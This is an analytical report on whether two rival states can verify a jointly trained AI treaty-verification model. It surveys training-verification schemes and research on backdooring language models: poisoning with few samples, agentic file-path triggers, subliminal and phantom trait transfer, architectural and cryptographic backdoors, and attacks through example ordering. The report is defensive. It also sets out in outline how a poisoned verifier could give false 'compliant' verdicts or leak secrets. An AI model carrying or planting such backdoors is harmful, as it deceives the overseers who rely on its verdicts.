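| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

Sampling works well against violations that have to be large. Shavit proposes inspecting a sample of chips to find secret training runs, which occupy many chips for a long time. Shavit calculates that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, inspecting 771 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

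A backdoor can be much smaller. Liu and Sharma cite research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to attack language models of different sizes. A single batch in a large run can hold thousands of documents. A trainer could also alter the weights directly and record the change as one ordinary training step.

The checker would have to replay about 26% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps, and 95% of the run to have the same chance of catching a single bad step. When the model is small, the states save very little by replaying only part of the run.

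Besides citing deterrence, Shavit argues for cheaper checks on the grounds that the strictest verification may make states less likely to comply, and that a 1% overhead is much easier to accept than 20%. This argument is weaker for a single model that costs $117,000 to train.

### Testing what the model remembers

Proof of training data, a method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, avoids replaying most of the training. A language model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so the checker measures a saved checkpoint's error on the batches that the trainer claims came just before it. If the model shows no sign of having recently learned them, the claim is probably false. This takes much less computation than retraining because the checker mostly has to run the model, not train it.

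The test detects missing data better than added data, although added data matters more to two states worried about a backdoor. If a trainer uses every declared example and secretly adds some poisoned ones, the model will still have memorized the declared examples. When Liu and Sharma compared the test with their own method, it could not reliably detect such additions.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system, Training Witnesses, does replay steps, but during the run. A program on the trainer's machine records every update, including a hash of the data, a hash of the optimizer state and a sketch of the weights. It makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the small result. The program chooses pseudo-randomly whether to replay an update only after recording it, so the trainer cannot know in advance which updates are safe to falsify.

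With 1% of updates replayed, training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. When Liu and Sharma tampered with the training data by adding, removing and replacing sequences, the system detected nearly every attack in the range that earlier research suggests would be effective. However, they spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a trainer confined it to one update, replaying 1% of updates would miss it 99% of the time.

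The proven guarantee is weaker still. When the program replays an update, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If a trainer finds a change that leaves the sketch and the optimizer state correct, only the chosen weight can reveal it, so a replay has only a one in a thousand chance of detecting a change to a thousandth of the weights. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes in a model with 100 million weights. The sketch detected all the attempts they report, which is encouraging but does not rule out a better attack.

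A more basic objection for rival states is that the recording program runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma hide the program's secret keys inside deliberately obscured software and assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. They call this an engineering assumption. It may be acceptable between a researcher and a reviewer, but a government could assign its best engineers to break the program on hardware it fully controls.

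The states could avoid the assumption if the checking state chose the steps itself, after the trainer had committed to its checkpoints, and replayed them on its own machines. The trainer would then have to keep those checkpoints. For a model with seven billion weights, each checkpoint would take about 84 gigabytes with a common optimizer in FP32, so 500 would take 42 terabytes. The states could afford this storage, but the check would be just as likely to miss a few bad steps.

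The saving is small if both states have identical chips. Two full runs of the example model would cost about $240,000 to $250,000, while one run with a 19% overhead would cost about $139,000. The saving could be more than $5 million if the states had different chips and both had to use RepOps. Even then, the checking state would give up its own copy of the model and would have only a 1% chance of catching a single bad step.

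### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can cover every training step without the checker replaying any of them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that proves a committed model came from correct training on committed data. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes the checker 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of training steps.

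The difficult part is producing the proof. With the method of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, the trainer needed 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of only 16 examples. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The method is 24 times faster than a general-purpose one, but still far too slow for a language model. Two states could retrain a classifier of this size many times in the time it would take to prove one run.

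Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to make such proofs practical for frontier models by checking only samples. Before training, the trainer commits to the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while separate devices record the traffic between machines. An inspector later picks a step, and the trainer repeats it on its GPUs and proves in zero knowledge that selected numbers agree with both the hashes and the declared calculation. This system would prove the floating-point calculation the GPU actually performed, whereas earlier systems first convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic.

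Nobody has built the complete system. The cost of repeatable training was measured, but the proving times and costs are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in the GPU's own arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this for a full language model, and they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.

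The design also samples in two stages, first choosing steps and then numbers within them. If a fraction *f* of the numbers in a result are wrong and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of missing every wrong number is (1 − f)ᵏ. With 4,605 checks, an error that affects 1% of the numbers has about one chance in 10²⁰ of going undetected, but one that affects a single number in a million would be missed more than 99% of the time unless another part of the system caught it.

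Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one whole step of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Their suggested audit of a 100,000-step run would cost $326,000 and include ten of these proofs, along with thousands of narrower ones. Proving all 100,000 steps in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself.

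## Whether agreed data can hide a backdoor

Matching weights give no protection against poisoned examples in the agreed data, because both states would train the same backdoor into the verifier. Researchers have planted backdoors with 250 documents among billions of tokens. They have also changed models' behaviour with examples that an AI judge could not pick out even when told how the attack worked. The largest tests so far, though, used poison that a careful reader would notice, and researchers have shown the unrecognisable kind only in small training runs.

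A state that had missed the poison would take the matching hash as evidence that the installed model is the right one. Comparing hashes would also protect the attack. If one of that state's engineers quietly removed a suspicious example, the hashes would differ, and the states would search for the first disagreement and return to the poisoned version.

Methods that check a training run with less computation also miss backdoors in agreed data. Liu and Sharma's method lets a checker test whether a particular sample was used in training. This would expose undeclared data, but a poisoned sample that both states had declared would pass.

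A treaty partner also has advantages that most attackers lack. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public data as "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot know whether the developer will use the poisoned text. A rival that helped write the recipe knows exactly which data will be used. It can test a backdoor by training trial models on the data before proposing it, which would cost about $58 per run for the fine-tuned verifier priced earlier. Once the hashes match, the rival also has an exact copy of the installed model and can test its trigger on that.

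### What each state would want from a backdoor

A host state would want a false "compliant", and it could use almost any trigger because it produces its own logs.

An inspecting state might want a backdoor that causes false alarms, which would give it a pretext to accuse its rival or demand a more intrusive inspection. It might also want one that leaks secrets, by making the verifier return "not compliant" for any data centre working on a certain weapons project. Separate verdicts on 30 data centres would then show which of them work on it. The host would dispute those verdicts, but the inspecting state would already have the information. However, the inspecting state cannot write the host's logs, so the backdoor's trigger has to be something that occurs in them anyway.

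In a mutual treaty, the same model reads both states' logs, so a trigger that produces false "compliant" verdicts would also work for the rival if the rival found it. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to attack AI models in this way, and say the main restraint is the diplomatic consequences of being caught.

### Poison in large training runs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string.

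The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 documents were not enough. The larger models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Attackers had previously seemed to need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, so a larger training set would have required more poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set only makes the poison harder to find.

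Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller tests. In one, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on that backdoor.

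These behaviours are simpler than approving a log that shows a treaty violation. A model can produce gibberish without understanding its input, but a poisoned verifier would have to read complicated logs correctly in every case except the one the attacker cares about. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Their backdoors also faded with further clean training, and those planted while training from scratch did not survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

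A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour that did survive. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The agent was supposed to run a command the attacker had chosen when the trigger was present.

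One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. The file-path trigger also worked for paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

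This matters most for an inspecting state, which needs a trigger that its rival's logs already contain. File paths and project names are the kind of text a verifier would read. But the 92.7% figure overstates the danger to a treaty, because the agent had 32 chances, whereas a verifier would normally give one verdict per log.

The results depended strongly on model size. With the file-path trigger, success fell to 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so a small verifier might be harder to attack this way. The attack also used roughly 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues had needed. The backdoor still worked occasionally in the largest model with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, though Hu and colleagues ran each of the lower amounts only once.

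Ordinary testing did not reveal the attack. The poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

### Poisoned classifiers

A verifier model resembles a safety classifier, which labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked an existing classifier with 12 billion weights by poisoning at most 1%, or about 60, of the 6,000 examples used to fine-tune it.

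The tests produced both false alarms and missed attacks, either of which a treaty cheat might want. In one test, the classifier flagged 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned either of two competing products. An inspecting state could use the same kind of error to find out whether a named project appears in its rival's logs. In other tests, when the trigger was present, the classifier missed up to 96% of attacks, including kinds it had been explicitly trained on.

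*ToxScreen* (2026) adds evidence from roughly 800 language models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, that were deliberately backdoored to test ways of finding hidden triggers. One of the four planted behaviours is misjudging whether something is safe. The triggers worked reliably, and the backdoors barely reduced performance on clean tasks.

The classifier attack needed far fewer examples than a large training run contains, but that also makes the poison easier to look for. Huang and colleagues put harmless text labelled "unsafe" into the training set. Someone who read all 6,000 examples carefully would have a good chance of noticing the wrong labels.

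### Examples with nothing visibly wrong

Poisoned examples can have correct labels, so checking only the labels can miss them. In 2019, Turner and colleagues placed a trigger in images that kept their correct labels. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can learn to classify such images by their content and ignore the trigger, so Turner and colleagues made that content harder to learn from.

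Training on true statements can also change a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 American bird names that had gone out of use since 1838. The model began to behave like someone from the 19th century in other contexts too, although the names were authentic and none of the training answers showed this wider behaviour.

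The same research introduced inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from other examples, rather than memorising a connection between them as in the attacks described so far. Banerjee and Aarne point out that neither then has to appear in the training data, so a search for either would find nothing.

Suppose, for example, that State A supplies correctly labelled logs from eight of its data centres. The logs from centres 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all compliant, and those from centres 1, 3, 5 and 7 all show violations. A model trained on these logs might learn that even-numbered centres are compliant. It could then classify a violation at centre 10 as compliant, even though the training data include no logs from centre 10 and no violations labelled "compliant". Nobody has tested such an attack on a treaty verifier, and a model that learned to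 recognise violations properly would be less likely to rely on the centre numbers.

A reader who knows about this kind of attack may be able to recognise it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a description of the attack and two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, and the judge flagged all the poisoned examples in both. A simpler check for unusual word frequencies, also designed with knowledge of the attack, caught one dataset but missed the other completely.

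### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some poisoned data seems to contain nothing recognisable as poison. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's trait, although the lists never mentioned it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

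The effect occurred when the student and teacher had started from the same model. It almost disappeared when the researchers used data from GPT-4o to train Qwen, a model from another developer.

A toy example shows why a shared starting point might matter. Suppose a single weight, *w*, affects both how a model continues lists of numbers and how strongly its answers favor owls. The number score is 2*w* and the owl score is 3*w*. The teacher and student models both start with *w* = 1. Further training moves the teacher to *w* = 1.5, which raises its number score from 2 to 3 and its owl score from 3 to 4.5. If the student learns to reproduce the number score of 3, its *w* must also become 1.5, which raises its owl score to 4.5. A student of a different design might use separate weights for numbers and owls, so it could match the teacher's number score without changing its owl score.

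The need for shared starting weights would help two states that train a verifier from scratch. They fix the data before they draw the seed for the starting weights, so no teacher model that shares those weights can have written the data. They lose this protection if they start from a public base model, because either state could download it in advance, give its copy a hidden trait and have that copy write examples for the joint training set.

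Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small added matrices. Clarke and colleagues also saw subliminal learning when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued. The two states could therefore reduce the risk by avoiding LoRA.

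Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase existing text without changing the meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. This happened even when the paraphrases were strictly filtered for accuracy, and even when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an independent replication with a model of eight billion weights.

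*Phantom Transfer* showed that training data can pass a hidden preference between models that don't share a starting model. Draganov and colleagues instructed Gemma-3, an open model from Google, to favour a particular religion, politician or country while writing short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. One of the remaining answers was "59°", a converted temperature. GPT-4.1 and models from other developers still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

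Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. An AI judge that knew the method and the target flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as it would flag in clean data. After another AI model reworded every answer in the data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 44% of replies, down from 64%. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. Another version of the attack produced the preference mainly when the request mentioned Ronald Reagan, so the method can also plant a backdoor.

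These results do not show that a verifier could learn to pass violations in this way. Favouring a religion is a broad tendency that could affect many word choices, whereas a wrong verdict on one kind of log is much narrower. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test this with human readers.

### Whether the states could read everything

Suppose the training set has 10,000 labelled cases and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about six weeks for a team of 20. Each state could have several analysts check every case independently.

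If the states trained the base model themselves on two trillion tokens, the data would contain roughly 1.5 trillion words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 100 million hours, which is a year's work for 50,000 people. At $20 an hour, the reading would cost $2 billion, compared with about $117,000 for the training itself.

Reading a random sample of the corpus would not help much. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains two billion documents, and a sample of a million would have only about a 12% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents. Sampling would work better on the 10,000 cases. If 1% of them were poisoned, a random sample of 500 would include at least one poisoned case more than 99% of the time.

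An AI model could read the whole corpus much more cheaply. Reading a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so using a model with seven billion weights would cost roughly $39,000. However, the uninformed judge in *Phantom Transfer* flagged 7.8% of the examples in clean data, and the same rate here would leave 156 million documents for people to check. The states could delete all the flagged documents unread, but they would still have to agree on which model to trust as the reader.

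Reading every case in the small training set would still not guarantee that it was clean, because some patterns, like the one in the example of the numbered data centres, are visible only when somebody compares many cases. Analysts could easily check whether any one of 1,000 log features predicts the label suspiciously well. But a backdoor could depend on a combination of three features, and there are about 166 million such combinations. If chance alone made one in a million look suspicious, the analysts would have about 166 false leads.

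The table shows the size of each test and how easily a reader could find the poisoned examples. The last column is a judgement based on what those examples contained, because none of the studies measured how well people could find them.

| Work | Planted behaviour | Scale | Could a careful reader find the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | Yes, the documents contain gibberish |
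| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Yes, the documents show or describe the behaviour |
| Huang and colleagues | Wrong safety verdicts | 12 billion weights, 6,000 fine-tuning examples | Probably, harmless text has the label "unsafe" |
| Clarke and colleagues, bird names | A 19th-century manner after a trigger | 8 billion weights, 600 poisoned examples | Only as a pattern, since each name is authentic |
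| Draganov and colleagues | A hidden preference, with or without a trigger | GPT-4.1, about 50,000 fine-tuning examples | Probably not |

Crude poison may therefore be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens, because nobody can read all of it. Analysts should find crude poison in a small corpus, but researchers have demonstrated harmless-looking poison at that scale.

### Whether it helps if each state supplies half

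If each state supplies half the data, each has to check only the other's half, and if it finds poison it knows which state supplied it. That could deter an attack, but it would not settle responsibility if both halves drew on public text, because an outsider might have planted the poison. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher created a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing text in public code repositories.

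If one state supplied clean data for half the training set, that would not necessarily prevent the other from planting a backdoor. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, adding clean data makes little difference. In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, but the version with a trigger still worked when half the data were clean.

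Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same model without the instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The bird names gave a similar result. Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones raised the share of answers to Michael in the 19th-century manner from 8.1% to 71.9%.

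The same thing happened in a small image classifier trained to misread handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 7 if the image contained a white patch. The patch made the classifier misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when it was trained without clean versions of 0 to 4, and 60.5% when it was trained with 9,000 of them.

Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model to identify the trigger. If every list of numbers comes from the German-speaking teacher, the model can associate the hidden trait with lists of numbers in general, and the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. Once it also sees lists without the trait, the name Michael is what separates the two groups. A simple formula gives the share of the trait, *L*, that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

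L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and *c* represents its resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 (illustrative values), then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (*q* = 1) reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples (*q* = 0) instead leaves *L* at about 3%.

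A joint training set could easily have this structure. State A's logs might all contain features that State B's lack, such as State A's file names or date format. If State A poisoned its half, those features could serve as the trigger, and State B's unpoisoned logs would supply the contrast. State B might train a test model on State A's half alone and find nothing wrong. It would have to train the model on the combined data, and would then find the backdoor only if its tests happened to include the trigger and check for the right behaviour.

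Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where data came from before the data are mixed, but they have not tested this. The two states would have to convert all logs to one format and replace names with neutral codes. The analysts would also have to be sure that the verifier did not need the information they removed.

### When one side's model writes or labels the data

The states would probably need some artificial cases, because few real treaty violations will have been recorded. A language model could write thousands of realistic logs in a day. But if State A's model writes them, State A may be able to pass a hidden preference to the verifier that State B cannot find by reading the logs. Given the results in *Phantom Transfer*, State B could not rely on a different base model for protection.

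State B might use its own model to reword the logs. That would weaken State A's influence without removing it. Gisler and colleagues showed that faithful paraphrases can carry the paraphrasing model's preferences, so rewording would also give State B a chance to influence the verifier.

Using a model only to label existing logs is probably safer. Draganov and colleagues found that a student model picked up a hidden preference much more readily from answers to open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, than from answers to requests with few reasonable responses. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, the student named the target of the preference more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth for more restricted requests. A label of "compliant" or "not compliant" leaves even less freedom. Each state could also label every log separately, using its own model or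 analysts, and both could then examine any disagreements. That should expose wrong labels, but a correctly labeled example can still be poisoned.

The states could avoid language models by writing a simple program that generates logs from agreed rules. Both sides could read its code and list every feature it can produce. They could also have it vary each feature independently of the label, so that centre numbers, file names and dates do not predict the verdict. This would remove patterns like the one in the numbered data centres, but a verifier trained only on such logs might perform poorly on real ones.

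## Whether the code, the seeds or the tools can hide a backdoor

Even if the agreed data contain no backdoor, one state could hide one elsewhere in the training recipe. Researchers have built backdoors into the structure of a network, where they survive retraining from scratch. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain simple models, a trainer who controls only the random choices can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. The two states can easily remove this second danger by drawing the random seed together. It is harder to rule out a backdoor in the code or in the tools that turn it into a running program. A fault in shared tools would give both states the same wrong weights, so comparing the weights would not reveal it.

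Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned data as the main route for a backdoor and give the other routes lower priority. They focus on frontier models, whose developers write their own training code, but a rival state would help write the training code for a treaty verifier.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

Most backdoors are in the weights, so retraining from scratch removes them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead put one in the architecture, the part of the code that defines the layers and how they connect. They added a path from the input image straight to a late layer, containing a fixed calculation with no weights to learn. The calculation gives almost nothing for an ordinary image, but if the image has a small checkerboard in one corner, it gives a very large number that outweighs what the rest of the network has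 computed.

They then acted as an honest user would, keeping the architecture but replacing the weights with new random ones and training the network on different images, photographs of celebrities. Backdoors from poisoned data or direct changes to the weights disappeared, but the architectural one remained. The checkerboard made the network label every face in one set of examples as Will Smith and cut its accuracy to the level of guessing, about an eighth of its normal value.

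Training did not remove the backdoor because the backdoor did not affect the training error. Suppose a verifier outputs "not compliant" when its score is above zero, and the code subtracts 100 from the score if a log contains a secret trigger. If no training example contains the trigger, the code never subtracts the 100 during training, so the gradients never adjust the weights to compensate for it.

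In this first version, the attacker could cause errors but not choose them, and training sometimes cancelled the effect. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) overcame both limits by building logic gates from ordinary operations such as addition and subtraction, again without any weights to learn. Such gates can form any yes-or-no test, so the attacker can make the network detect any trigger, and the test works the same way however the network is trained.

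A dormant branch of this kind also has no effect on the weights. The two states could therefore have clean weights with matching hashes and still run them inside a program with a backdoor, so they have to hash and examine the program that will read the logs as well as the weights.

### Whether reviewers would notice

Both states can understand the architecture by reading it, which they can't do with the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network that has a direct path from input to output, or using software to look for components whose outputs always stay within the same limits. Many modern networks have connections that skip layers, so the states would need a narrower rule than the first, such as banning any path that avoids the learned weights.

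People do badly at finding these backdoors by eye. In Langford and colleagues' study, developers recognised suspicious components in only 37% of cases. When they chose between a clean model and a backdoored one, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time. Language models were better than the developers at detecting the backdoors.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students. Each reviewed clean and backdoored code for two models that handle both images and text. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored versions. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them another five minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors,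 and nobody found the other. The planted code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file.

The attack by Briglia and colleagues came close to what a cheating host state would want. With the trigger present, two models classified every harmful test image as harmless, and without it they performed as usual. However, the researchers added the backdoor to models that were already trained, and they had to know how those models represented harmful content. A state that had to fix the architecture before anyone drew the seed would not know how the final verifier would represent such content. It would have to use fixed logic like that of Langford and colleagues.

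Two governments could assign specialists to the code for months, so these studies are weak evidence of how well those specialists would do. But the practitioners had an easier task in one respect, because they knew which file to read, whereas a real recipe also includes the training libraries. The tools that might help are also hard to judge. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark has detailed records of structural backdoors for testing defences.

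The states could make the reviewers' work easier by choosing a plain, well-studied architecture, allowing only a short list of operations, and requiring a reason for any addition. Each state could also write its own program to run the model from the same mathematical description. With the same weights and exact arithmetic, the two programs should give identical scores for every log, so a hidden branch in one of them would cause a mismatch the first time both scored a log containing the trigger.

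Other parts of the code can also hide a backdoor. Langford and colleagues list earlier attacks through the loss function, which defines the error that training reduces, and through augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training examples. They also list an attack through quantisation, which stores finished weights in fewer bits so that the model runs faster. If the states want to compress the verifier this way, they should make compression part of the recipe and compare hashes of the compressed file.

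### The order of the examples

An attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training examples, even if every example is genuine and correctly labelled. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues did this by changing only the program that selects examples for each batch.

The attack works because training updates the weights using a batch's average gradient, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight, and a poisoned example would have a gradient of −6. Two clean examples with gradients of −9 and −3 also average −6, so a batch of those two moves the weight exactly as the poisoned example would. A real network has many weights, each with its own gradient, so an attacker can only find clean batches whose gradients roughly match those of the poisoned example.

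The two states can prevent this by shuffling the data with the agreed generator and a seed that neither of them chose. A random shuffle is extremely unlikely to produce the long series of chosen batches that the attack needs. The states should be wary of any proposal to arrange the data by hand. Developers sometimes present easy examples before hard ones, and a state could use that as an excuse to control the order. If the states want such stages, they can still shuffle the examples within each stage.

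### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results that limit a reviewer's ability to catch backdoors, even through extensive testing or close inspection of the weights. The paper concerns customers who pay another company to train a model.

The first result concerns testing and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. A host state might hide a signature in the last digits of the timestamps in its logs.

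Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, an attacker can backdoor a model from any training procedure, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing examples of the trigger doesn't help anyone find new ones, because each signature works only for its own message.

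Testing cannot detect the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it from someone who examines the network. Two states that train from scratch could find it in the architecture and reject it, even though they could never trigger it. A public base model is riskier because the check could be somewhere in its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that most natural versions of the check survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning the base model would not reliably remove it.

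The second result covers full inspection, but only for particular kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer, which gives a verdict by the formula

verdict = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here *x* is the input, a list of numbers. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ, the weights in the final sum.

A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn, or by any number of whole turns plus a half. Suppose the input is a single number and the three values of *g* are 0.5, 1.5 and −2.5. Adding 1 to the input moves the three angles by that many turns, so every cosine changes sign and the verdict flips. Anyone would notice that all three values end in .5. But if the input is a long list of numbers, the attacker can choose values that look random and produce such shifts only when combined with a secret list, the key. Adding the key to an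 input then flips the verdict.

The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers. Even someone who has the weights, the data and all the random numbers cannot feasibly detect the interference. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. This backdoor depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. Anyone who sees one triggered input for either backdoor can learn to make others, which the signatures prevent.

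If this worked for a treaty verifier, matching weights would not reveal the backdoor, because both the state that chose the seed and its rival would have followed the recipe exactly.

### What the theorems mean for modern networks

The second result covers models whose random values stay fixed during training. It does not cover the networks that developers use today, because training them changes the weights in every layer. The pattern that holds the backdoor might not survive thousands of updates. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave this question open.

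*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions two later studies that took other approaches. Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024, and Christiano and colleagues studied an attacker who can choose the model's whole function. A state that edited the weights by hand would fail the hash comparison, unless the edit was already in an agreed base model.

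Kaneko's own result is more encouraging. It concerns a trigger that follows a secret rule and reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the model can learn the rule through training, a defender with as many examples, marked to show which contain the trigger, can use the same training method to recover it. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

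Kaneko tested two secret rules of the same form, one easy and one cryptographically hard, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. With the hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is of limited use to a treaty inspector, who doesn't know which examples contain the trigger. Kaneko states that the result does not cover detecting a backdoor. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker tailored to a secret key. The proof requires the architecture, settings and random numbers to be chosen without regard to the trigger. A joint seed would guarantee this for the random numbers, closing one route by which a rival could hide a trigger cryptographically.

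### Tossing a coin between rivals

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several remedies for rigged random numbers. The customer could supply the numbers, or the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly. Several parties could also generate them together with a coin-tossing protocol like the one Manuel Blum described in 1981, provided at least one party is honest. This last option suits the two rivals best, because neither would let the other supply the numbers.

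Suppose the states need a seed between 0 and 99. State A secretly picks 37 and State B picks 85. Each publishes a commitment to its number, and only when both commitments are public do they reveal the numbers. They add them and keep the last two digits:

37 + 85 = 122, so the seed is 22

The commitments make State B choose its number before it knows anything about State A's. Otherwise, State B could wait to see State A's 37 and then choose 13 to get a seed of 50.

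The seed is random as long as one state picks its number at random. Whatever number B has chosen, each of the 100 possible seeds comes from exactly one choice by A. If A picks with fair dice, all the seeds are equally likely, even if B picked its number as part of a plan, so A doesn't need to trust B.

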